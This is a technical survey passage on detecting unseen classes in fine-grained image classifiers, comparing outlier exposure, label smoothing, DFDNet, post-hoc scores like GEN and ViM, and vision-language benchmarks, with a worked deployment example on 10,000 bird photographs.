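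The invented classifier with two features can illustrate how adding the gradient makes an outlier, if we treat the features as pixels. Species B is at (1, 1), where the first number marks a bird and the second is bill length. Suppose B's logit is half the logit difference, 5x₁(x₂ − 0.5). Its gradient at B is (2.5, 5), and adding 0.04 times this to B gives a virtual outlier at (1.1, 1.2). This outlier has the same bill length as the new long-billed bird that the classifier classified as B with 99.9% confidence, so training on it would probably reduce that confidence. Real changes to pixels are much less orderly, but this may be part of why adding the gradient works better than subtracting it, which would shorten the bill towards that of species A.

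In the same example, if the network ignores wing colour, its gradient is zero for that feature, and no value of α will change the wing colour. ASCOOD can only vary features the classifier already uses, whereas real images of related species can also differ in features it ignores.

The fine-grained evidence comes from two datasets, aircraft and cars, each tested with a single choice of held-out classes. Waterbirds doesn't add fine-grained evidence, because its classifier only separates waterbirds from landbirds and its main unknown images contain no birds.

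Adding the gradient may work less well on birds. On CIFAR-100, it gave an average FPR95 of 39.2% on unrelated datasets, compared with 29.9% for shuffling the pixels. Regmi suggests that the classifier, which was about 77% accurate, was not good enough for its gradients to locate the identifying pixels reliably. Zhang and colleagues' bird classifier was 82% accurate, which is closer to 77% than to the 90% and 94% on aircraft and cars. A builder working with birds should therefore try both kinds of virtual outlier on spare held-out species before choosing one.

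## Improving detection without any outliers

A rival view is that near misses are mainly a problem of representation. If a network has learned the features that separate 200 species of bird, a new species should stand out without any outlier training, so developers should improve the classifier instead. Much of the support for this view comes from Vaze and colleagues, who found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. The finding holds up fairly well, but improving the classifier still leaves a large part of the problem with lookalikes unsolved.

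### Accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones

Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on five small benchmarks, each split into known and unknown classes in five ways. The methods were a plain classifier, with its confidence as the detection score, and two versions of ARPL, which learns points in feature space that represent what each class is not. Across all the results, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

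Some of that correlation comes from differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to reject, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling the two datasets would produce a correlation even if better classifiers never improved detection on either.

Comparisons on a single dataset are more informative. For four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was 0.97. Among ResNets trained on ImageNet, it was 0.99 for hard unknowns and 1.00 for easy ones. Including other kinds of network lowered these correlations to 0.88 and 0.63, respectively.

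Another experiment changed the training of one small network step by step, with 20 Tiny ImageNet classes as known and 180 as unknown. Every step used the maximum logit as the score.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, random cropping | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
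| Gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together, but not in proportion. In the second row, accuracy rose by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2, whereas label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC. Label smoothing must therefore affect detection other than through accuracy. It doesn't help in every setting, since tuning for accuracy selected no smoothing on the other small benchmarks, and the study of torchvision models found that it hurt logit-based scores.

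The experiment also showed that the usual baseline had been weak. Earlier papers compared their methods with a plain classifier that had trained for only 30 passes through the training data and had an AUROC of 57.7% on this test. With the better training, the classifier reached 83.0%, slightly above ARPL retrained in a similar way (82.5%). OSRCI, which generates artificial unknowns for training, reached only 62.6% even after similar improvements.

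Better training can also widen a classifier's lead over outlier exposure on classes similar to the known ones. On CIFAR-10 images, a plain CIFAR-100 classifier beat outlier exposure's published AUROC by only two points. A classifier that a different team trained with carefully chosen image distortions beat it by 7.5 points, reaching 83.2%. On random noise, however, that classifier was still 17 points behind outlier exposure, so a good classifier does not replace outliers when the inputs are unrelated to the known classes.

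### Limits of the correlation

Vaze and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy might help, one of which is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly classifies 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration concerns only images of known classes, so a calibrated bird classifier could still be 99% confident about a new species.

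The other reason concerns the length of the feature vector. Without its constant term, the logit of class c is

$$z_c = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert \cos\theta_c,$$

where θ_c is the angle between the class's weights and the features. For a clear training image, a longer h widens the true class's lead and lowers the loss. For an ambiguous one it may strengthen the wrong classes too, so training keeps h short. In a CIFAR-10 network, the features of known classes grew much longer during training than those of unknown classes, and length alone was a good detection score. This should help with a new bird that the network finds ambiguous, but not with one that clearly shows the marks of a known species.

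Because accuracy and detection are correlated, it is reasonable to try standard improvements first and to expect the more accurate of two similar networks to detect more unknowns. But accuracy alone is not enough to choose a method. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark's birds, the plain classifier and the retrained ARPL had almost the same accuracy, 86.2% and 85.9%, but ARPL's AUROC was 4.8 points lower on easy unknowns and 3.8 points lower on hard ones. In the moth tests, giving each auxiliary species its own output improved accuracy in North America and Europe but worsened detection of local moths.

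Similar accuracy on two datasets does not mean similar detection of novel classes. Zhang and colleagues' plain classifiers were 89.6% accurate on Aircraft and 91.8% on Car, but their AUROC on held-out classes was 80.7% on Aircraft and 90.3% on Car.

The results on cars also show the limits of improving detection by raising accuracy on known classes. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the plain classifier identified 97.1% of known cars correctly, but its AUROC on hard unseen cars was only about 82%. Accuracy can rise by less than three points, so further progress in detecting unseen cars has to come from something that accuracy doesn't measure.

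### SmoothOperator and label smoothing for each image

Ordinary label smoothing takes the same share ε of every image's target and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ε = 0.3 and 100 species, the true species gets a target probability of 0.703. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead sets ε separately for each image.

Bahavan and colleagues add their method to training schemes that shape the feature space directly. In these schemes, one part of the loss pulls each image towards its own class, and another spreads the images or classes apart. A linear classifier then learns from the frozen features. Bahavan and colleagues show that the labels enter only the part that pulls, so smoothing the labels more weakens the pull.

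During training, a small extra classifier estimates how clearly each image's class stands out. Let u_i be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true one. The image's smoothing is then

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 + e^{|\alpha| u_i}},$$

where α controls how much the smoothing varies. Take ε = 0.3 and α = 2. A warbler with 90% for its own species and 5% for the runner-up gets a smoothing of 0.51. One with 40% for its own species and 45% for a relative gets 0.29, so training pulls it harder towards its class. The aim is to make the known classes compact and leave room between them for unknown ones.

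The table gives AUROC on easy and hard unknowns from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, using confidence as the score. Bahavan and colleagues added their method to four schemes, of which SpHOR is the strongest.

| Training | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 73.2 / 68.4 | 76.9 / 75.1 | 87.5 / 79.5 |
| SpHOR | 80.8 / 72.2 | 84.4 / 78.0 | 90.3 / 81.4 |
| SpHOR with SmoothOperator | 81.8 / 72.6 | 84.6 / 77.9 | 90.9 / 81.6 |

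SpHOR accounts for most of the improvement. Part of that gain comes from blending known images with each other, since AUROC on birds was only 78.0% and 70.1% without the blends. SmoothOperator adds at most about one point, and nothing on hard aircraft.

The paper's headline gain of up to 4.7% is relative and comes from a weaker scheme on hard aircraft, where OSCR rose from 64.5% to 67.5%, or three percentage points. OSCR is the area under the curve that plots the share of known images the system both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts.

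Treating images individually contributes little to even these small gains. SmoothOperator raised OSCR on hard unknowns by about 0.5 points, averaged over all schemes and datasets. Giving every image in a batch the batch's average smoothing instead reduced that gain by only 0.05 points. The average rises as the network grows more confident, from 0.3 to 0.52 on birds, and this gradual increase seems to account for most of the gain. A builder could try raising the smoothing during training without adjusting it for each image.

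Image size may matter more than any of this. Bahavan and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, and their best AUROC on birds was 83.2% for easy unknowns and 72.6% for hard ones. The plain classifier of Vaze and colleagues used 448 by 448 pixels and scored 5 and 7 points higher, respectively. It also trained for three times as many passes over the data and started from different weights, so size isn't the only possible cause. But a wing bar is easier to learn when it covers four times as many pixels, and larger images are simpler to try than a new loss.

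### DFDNet and the removal of style and background

Li and colleagues try to remove information that a classifier shouldn't need. Their network, DFDNet, suppresses the background and what they call style, which includes colour, texture and lighting.

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of images. DFDNet combines it with instance normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics and so removes differences such as overall brightness:

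$$f = \gamma f_{\text{batch}} + (1-\gamma) f_{\text{instance}}.$$

The network learns the weight γ. It also splits the result into frequencies with a Fourier transform and learns how much to reduce their amplitude, which carries much of the style. It keeps the phase, which carries more of the shapes.

To suppress the background, DFDNet marks the regions that the classifier relies on. A second branch of the network reconstructs the image from the features. The loss is lower when this branch reconstructs the marked regions well and everything else badly, so in a photo of a bird, the features keep information about the bird but lose information about its perch and the sky.

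The table gives TNR95 on held-out classes in the four environments of Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Bird | Aircraft | Car | Butterfly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ordinary network | 22.4 | 21.4 | 56.1 | 32.8 |
| DFDNet | 25.3 | 24.7 | 54.2 | 31.0 |
| MixOE-cut | 26.7 | 29.4 | 68.9 | 40.2 |
| DFDNet with MixOE-cut | 30.8 | 30.6 | 70.3 | 41.5 |

DFDNet alone improved detection on birds and aircraft but slightly worsened it on cars and butterflies. It did better when combined with MixOE-cut. Of 1,000 photographs of unseen bird species, the combination would accept 692 as known species, compared with 733 for MixOE-cut alone. Changing the network and training with outliers can therefore complement each other.

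The figures for the older methods probably come from Zhang and colleagues, so DFDNet's gains are measured against another group's results. Li and colleagues also don't report how much results vary between runs. A difference of one or two points could easily come from the training set-up.

Their tests on Bird also suggest that a simpler network may be enough for detecting unseen birds. Using both kinds of normalisation without the learned weight raised TNR95 on unseen birds from 22.4% to 25.5%, slightly more than the complete method did. Adding the learned weight and the Fourier step lowered it to 24.2%, and suppressing the background raised it to 25.3%. Meanwhile, TNR95 on unrelated pictures rose from 73.3% to 81.4%, so the more elaborate parts helped mainly with those. One reason may be that breast colour can distinguish two bird species, so colour isn't just style.

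### Better scores for an existing classifier

Changing the detection score requires no retraining. Regmi tested about twenty scores on the same aircraft and car classifiers. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC on held-out classes for a few of these scores, with outlier exposure for comparison.

| Method | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 63.8 / 80.5 | 58.2 / 87.1 |
| Energy | 51.2 / 85.8 | 59.4 / 86.8 |
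| GEN | 50.8 / 86.4 | 57.0 / 88.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.4 / 86.8 | 51.5 / 88.3 |
| ReAct | 60.1 / 83.6 | 45.5 / 88.9 |
| ViM | 57.5 / 79.2 | 54.8 / 82.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 56.8 / 82.9 | 60.3 / 85.6 |

GEN measures uncertainty from the probabilities of many classes instead of only the largest. It adds up

$$\sum_k p_k^{\gamma}(1-p_k)^{\gamma}$$

over the most likely classes, with a small γ such as 0.1, and treats a high total as a sign of novelty. A small γ makes minor probabilities count. A class with a probability of 0.1% contributes 0.50 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.0001% contributes 0.25, although confidence would hardly register either. ReAct instead caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits, because unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few extreme values that inflate the score.

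On aircraft, GEN's FPR95 was 6 points lower than outlier exposure's, even though GEN used no outliers in training. That gap is about as large as GEN's spread between runs, so the 3.5-point AUROC lead is better evidence. On cars, ReAct's FPR95 was 15 points lower than outlier exposure's and came close to MixOE's 42.0%. GEN might also improve a network trained with outliers, so these comparisons don't prove that the outliers were useless.

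No score was best on both datasets. ReAct was only slightly better than confidence on aircraft, and GEN was only slightly better than confidence on cars. The ranking also depends on how the classifier was trained. Energy had an AUROC 5 points above confidence for Regmi's aircraft classifier, but 1 point below it for Zhang and colleagues' classifier. It is therefore safer to compare several scores on spare held-out species than to pick the best one from a published table.

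ViM's results show most clearly why a test needs novel classes that resemble the known ones. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, ViM had a TNR95 on Bird of 84.8% for unrelated pictures, far above the 68.7% for confidence. For birds from unseen classes, its TNR95 was 8.9%, compared with 22.4% for confidence and 5% for random guessing.

The reason lies in what ViM measures. The features of known images vary mainly along a limited set of directions. ViM computes the length r of the part of the feature vector that these directions don't account for, turns it into an extra logit αr, and uses the softmax probability of that logit as the sign of novelty. This ranks images in the same order as

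$$S_{\text{ViM}} = S_{\text{energy}} - \alpha r.$$

A car produces combinations of features that no bird does, so its r is large. An unseen bird varies in the same ways as the known birds, so its r is probably no larger than theirs. Subtracting αr then adds noise. Suppose the negative energy averages 12 for known birds and 11 for new ones, while αr is around 10 for both but varies by 3 from one photograph to the next. That variation obscures the one-point difference. A car with a negative energy of 9 and an αr of 20 would still be easy to detect, because it would score −11 while both groups of birds would average about 1 or 2.

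ViM looks much better in Regmi's table, where its FPR95 is lower than that of confidence on both datasets. But in both studies, ViM has a lower AUROC than confidence on aircraft and cars. The FPR95 and TNR95 results may disagree because the definition of FPR95 is ambiguous. On one reading, Regmi's figure describes the opposite end of the ROC curve from TNR95, and a score can do well at one end and badly at the other.

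### Large pretrained models and the meaning of "novel"

Pretraining on a huge image collection can also improve the representation. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a frozen DINOv3-L, a large image network, and unlabelled CIFAR-100 images to distinguish CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 94.3%, close to the results of networks fine-tuned with labels. This strongly supports the representation view for everyday objects, but the pretraining images almost certainly included such objects, and the test provides little evidence about rare birds.

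Vision-language models can name a species without any list from the builder. *TerraIncognita* asked 12 of them to identify insects down to species, or to answer "Unknown" when they were unsure. The test had 200 images of known species and 237 of species that were probably absent from the models' labelled training data. The table gives the share of images on which a model correctly chose whether to name a species.

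| Model | Known species | Novel species |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 58.7 |
| o3 | 31.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0 | 87.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 87.8 |

The models with the highest figures for novel species rarely named a known one. Claude 3 Opus never did, so its 87.8% reflects constant caution rather than an ability to detect novelty. On known species, models got credit for giving any species name, even a wrong one. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of these images, but its species F1 score, which measures whether the names were right, was zero. The highest F1 score was 3%.

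An entomologist who reviewed about 20 of the answers found that the explanations were often no better. One model called a moth *Rivula propinqualis* because of its straw-yellow colour and resting posture, which many unrelated genera share. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

In this benchmark, "novel" refers to species so rare that a model has probably seen few or no labelled pictures of them, though this is hard to verify with web-scale pretraining. An expert might recognise some of these species at once.

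In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the unknown separately for each model. They measure how strongly the model matches pictures with short phrases. A concept counts as OOD for that model if the similarity between its picture and phrase is at or below the model's threshold τ. They set τ so that about 95% of 2,000 background pictures have no similarity above τ with any of the benchmark's phrases.

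The benchmark tested 37 models on 14,285 difficult pictures. The average share recognised was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025, so newer models weren't consistently better. But passing the threshold only shows that a picture fits its phrase. A photograph of an unseen warbler species might fit the name of a known one just as well, and the benchmark doesn't test for that.

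For a classifier with a fixed list, any class not on the list can still count as novel. The classifier should reject an unlisted bird even if the pretrained network saw thousands of pictures of it, and that pretraining could help it do so. Luo and colleagues describe NegLabel, a method that draws on pretraining by giving a vision-language model extra names as alternatives to the known classes. For a bird classifier, these could be the names of all other described species.

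This would work only if the model could match those names to the right pictures, and it wouldn't help with species that nobody has named. *FishNet++* (2025) tested this kind of matching on fish by asking open models to choose among text descriptions of 35,133 species. All the models struggled, and the best model for common species was not the best for rare ones.

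## Deciding whether a detector is good enough

After trying several of these remedies, a builder still has to decide whether the best detector is good enough to use. A benchmark score isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't reflect how often new species appear or how much harm each kind of mistake does. The score may also be misleading, so the builder needs to check the test first.

### Checking the test results

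These checks catch the most common faults.

1. Report fine-grained and coarse-grained unknowns separately. This exposes a detector that rejects only easy images. Suppose a bird test contains nine unrelated pictures for every unseen bird. With the TNR95 figures that Zhang and colleagues measured, the pooled result would be 64% for confidence alone and 90% for outlier exposure, although outlier exposure rejects slightly fewer of the new birds.
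2. Use several splits and show the result for each. This exposes a score that depends on which classes were held out. On the three Aircraft splits, MixOE-cut had a TNR95 of 39.8%, 23.7% and 24.9%. Its gain over the baseline was steadier, at 9.9, 7.8 and 6.4 points, so it is best to compare detectors split by split.
3. Report accuracy on the known classes. This exposes training that improves rejection but makes the classifier worse at naming. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, EnergyOE was the best detector without an extra class, but it lowered accuracy on apple-leaf diseases from 93.4% to 92.3%.
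4. Choose all settings without using the test unknowns. Otherwise a score may be high only because the settings fit the test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an update of the OpenOOD benchmark, has no classes in common between its tuning unknowns and its test unknowns.

### Tuning with practice unknowns

One way to meet the fourth check is to tune on unrelated images, as Zhang and colleagues did. This keeps the test fair but can't show whether a detector misses new bird species.

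Testing a detector only on unrelated pictures can mislead a builder. Of the nine detectors tested on Bird, EnergyOE was the best at rejecting unrelated pictures but the worst at rejecting unseen birds. A builder who looked only at the first result would have picked it over MixOE-cut.

The remedy is to practice on some known classes by treating them as unknown, as *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does.

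1. Pick some of the known classes at random and remove them from the training data.
2. Train a copy of the classifier on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat with other random picks until there are N copies.
4. Find the detector settings φ with the lowest average loss over all the copies:

$$\ell(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\phi;\, f_i,\, D_i^{\text{known}},\, D_i^{\text{practice}}).$$

5. Use those settings with the original classifier, which learned all the classes.

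Here f_i is one copy of the classifier, the two D's are the sets of images from its remaining and removed classes, and L measures how badly the detector separates the two sets. For example, L could be the negative of AUROC.

The choice of tuning images mattered most for detectors with many settings. PLF, a score that reshapes the features, has seven settings. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as unknowns, its AUROC was 65.4% after tuning on random noise and 78.7% after tuning on practice unknowns. Tuning on known images with small adversarial changes worked almost as well, at 78.0%. For a nearest-neighbour score with a single setting, tuning on noise and tuning on practice unknowns gave almost the same result.

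Mondal and colleagues also compared tuning on practice unknowns with tuning on the images that OpenOOD supplies. For ImageNet classifiers, OpenOOD's images come from a collection that the benchmark also uses as a far-OOD test. Across five detectors and two versions of ImageNet, tuning on practice unknowns gave a lower AUROC on far-OOD images in all ten comparisons, by up to 3.4 points. It gave a higher AUROC on near-OOD images in eight of the ten, by at most 1.3 points. As expected, tuning on near misses favoured the detection of near misses, but the benefit in these tests was small.

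These experiments tuned scores for everyday classes rather than outlier training for birds, but the same procedure could be used to choose the weight of the outlier loss, or to choose between OE and MixOE. With 200 known species, a builder might hold out 20, compare methods trained on the other 180, and repeat this with different species held out. The final classifier would then learn all 200. The builder must set a new threshold for it, because adding classes changes the confidence scores. None of these steps should use the species reserved for the final test.

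The number of practice classes seems to matter little. Each detector's average AUROC changed by less than a point as the number of ImageNet-200 classes held out varied from 10 to 40. Some earlier studies, such as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) and *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019), held out half the classes. Half seems too many for birds, because a network trained on only 100 species may not learn the features that separate 200. *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021) proposes holding out about a tenth, with several random splits.

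If images of real unknowns exist, some can be used to tune the detector. Roy and colleagues set aside a separate group of rare skin conditions for this. They also gave the training, tuning and test groups a similar mix of low-, medium- and high-risk conditions so they could check whether a detector was missing the dangerous ones.

### An illustration with 10,000 photographs

Suppose a monitoring project collects 10,000 photographs of birds, and 200 of them (2%) show species that the classifier never learned. The threshold flags 5% of the 9,800 photographs of known species, which makes 490 false alarms. The detection rates are the Bird averages from Zhang and colleagues.

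| | Confidence alone (TNR95 22.4%) | MixOE-cut (TNR95 26.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| New birds flagged | 45 | 53 |
| New birds missed | 155 | 147 |
| Known birds flagged by mistake | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flagged photographs that show new birds | 8.4% | 9.8% |

An expert would have to check about twelve flagged photographs to find one new bird if the detector uses confidence alone, and about ten if it uses MixOE-cut. Either is still much better than checking photographs at random, since only one in 50 shows a new bird.

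Most alarms are false because new birds are rare. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the images a deployed model receives as a mixture in which an unknown share π is OOD. If the detector flags a share f of known images, the share of its alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TNR}}{\pi\,\text{TNR} + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With π at 2% and f at 5%, even a detector that caught all 200 new birds would have a precision of only 29%. If 20% of the photographs showed new species, confidence alone would reach 53% precision. TNR95 and AUROC don't depend on π, so both would be the same in either case. To estimate π, a project needs experts to identify a random sample of all its photographs, not just the flagged ones.

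In this example, MixOE-cut finds only eight more new birds than confidence alone, so its better classification may be a stronger reason to choose it than its better detection. It raised classification accuracy on Bird from 82.1% to 83.5%, which would mean about 137 more of the 9,800 known birds are named correctly, before any are flagged.

Moving the threshold trades missed new birds against false alarms. The next table shows this for confidence alone. The published averages give only one row, so the other rows are estimates. They assume that the scores of known and new birds follow two bell curves, chosen to match a TNR95 of 22.4% and an AUROC of 77%.

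| Known birds flagged | False alarms | New birds flagged | New birds missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 12 | 188 | 11% |
| 5% | 490 | 45 | 155 | 8% |
| 10% | 980 | 73 | 127 | 7% |
| 30% | 2,940 | 140 | 60 | 5% |

As the false-alarm rate rises, each extra new bird found brings more false alarms. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% adds about 12 false alarms per extra bird, going from 5% to 10% adds about 17, and going from 10% to 30% adds about 29. A survey looking for undescribed species might accept 29 false alarms per extra bird. An identification app probably wouldn't, because it would withhold an answer from 30% of the people who photographed a known bird.

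### Known birds in unfamiliar conditions

The example assumes that the detector flags 5% of known birds in use, as it did in the test. If the project's photographs are darker or blurrier than the ones used to set the threshold, the rate could be much higher. At 15%, the detector would raise 1,470 false alarms.

Training with outliers can also reduce the classifier's accuracy on such photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet images as outliers. The tests included artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of similar everyday classes from two other collections. Over three runs, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%, though it improved detection of most kinds of unknown. It also reduced accuracy on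 ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

A possible reason is that known objects in unfamiliar conditions share features with the outliers. Training the network to be uncertain about those features would also shrink the correct class's margin over the others, so a small disturbance could change the prediction. These networks trained with outliers for 100 passes, so ten passes of fine-tuning may do less damage. But the small accuracy losses that Zhang and colleagues found after fine-tuning were on ordinary test images, so a builder should also measure accuracy and false alarms on known birds photographed at dusk, from a distance or with a different camera.

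Wang and colleagues propose Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA) to measure naming and rejection together. At a given threshold, it is

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{n_{\text{accepted, named correctly}} + n_{\text{rejected OOD, named wrongly}}}{n_{\text{ID}} + n_{\text{OOD}}}.$$

In this measure, the OOD images can include known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a blurred photograph of a robin. The detector succeeds if it accepts the photograph when the classifier calls it a robin, or rejects it when the classifier would have called it a wren. Rejecting a robin that the classifier would have named correctly is a mistake. Every name the classifier can give a new species is wrong, so rejecting the image is the only success.

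Wang and colleagues average OAA over all thresholds. With confidence as the score, the average was 66.1% for ordinary training and 62.3% for outlier exposure with general web photographs as outliers. Like the CIFAR-10 experiment, this result shows that outlier exposure can do more harm than good. But the average includes thresholds that nobody would use, so a builder should also report OAA at the threshold chosen for deployment.

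OAA gives every photograph the same weight, which is a problem when new species are rare. In the example with 10,000 photographs, accepting everything gives an OAA of 80.5%. Using confidence as the detector, with the usual threshold, gives at most 80.9%, and only if the classifier would have misnamed all 490 known birds flagged by mistake. If those birds were as easy to name as the rest, OAA would fall to 76.9%. By this measure, using no detector could be better. A project that cares more about finding new species should penalize each missed one more heavily.

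### What to do with flagged photographs

One option is to send every flagged photograph to an expert. This works if the project can manage the checks, about 540 for every 10,000 photographs in the example. However, these checks would not reach the 155 new birds that confidence alone would miss. Those birds would make up 1.6% of the accepted photographs, so an expert who checked 500 accepted photographs at random would find about eight. Random checks are a slow way to discover species, but they show roughly how many new birds the detector is missing.

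Another option is to name the genus instead of the species. An ordinary classifier can do this by adding up the probabilities of all the species in a genus. If it gives 45% to one warbler and 40% to another in the same genus, the genus gets at least 85%, even though neither species reaches 50%.

Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), the team that developed MixOE, build this choice into the classifier in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*. Their network arranges the classes in a tree and computes a probability for each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the label at its end. For example, a bird might have a 97% probability of belonging to a family, 90% for a genus given that family, and 50% for a species given that genus. The family, genus and species labels then have probabilities of 97%, 87% and 44%.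 If each label needs at least 80%, the classifier stops at the genus.

The tree-based classifier can err by going too far down the tree and giving a new bird the name of a related species, or by stopping too early and giving a known bird only its genus. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it detected held-out classes better than the methods it was compared with. On the full ImageNet, it came within 2% of the best method. The experiments did not include a dataset of closely related species.

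The evidence from real species is less encouraging. *Digital Taxonomist* (2021), a system that identifies plants in community scientists' photographs, was tested on 330 species left out of its training. The table shows how often it was correct at each taxonomic level.

| Level | Species seen in training | Unseen species |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 79.0% | – |
| Genus | 83.4% | 24.3% |
| Family | 87.3% | 41.9% |
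| Order | 88.5% | 50.2% |
| Taxonomic class | 97.2% | 85.6% |

For an unseen plant, the genus was wrong about three times out of four. These results cover all images, and the system had no rule for stopping at a broader level, so one that named the genus only when confident might do better. Birds may differ from plants. But a builder shouldn't assume that a detector that fails to recognise a new species will at least get the genus right.

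For species seen in training, genus accuracy was only 4.4 points higher than species accuracy, so naming the genus instead of the species would have avoided about a fifth of the errors. This result matters for the bird example because most of the flagged photographs there show known species.

Broad labels can still help experts share the work. *Digital Taxonomist* suggests using them to send each photograph to the right specialist. A wrong family label would then waste some time, but it wouldn't enter the project's records as an identification.
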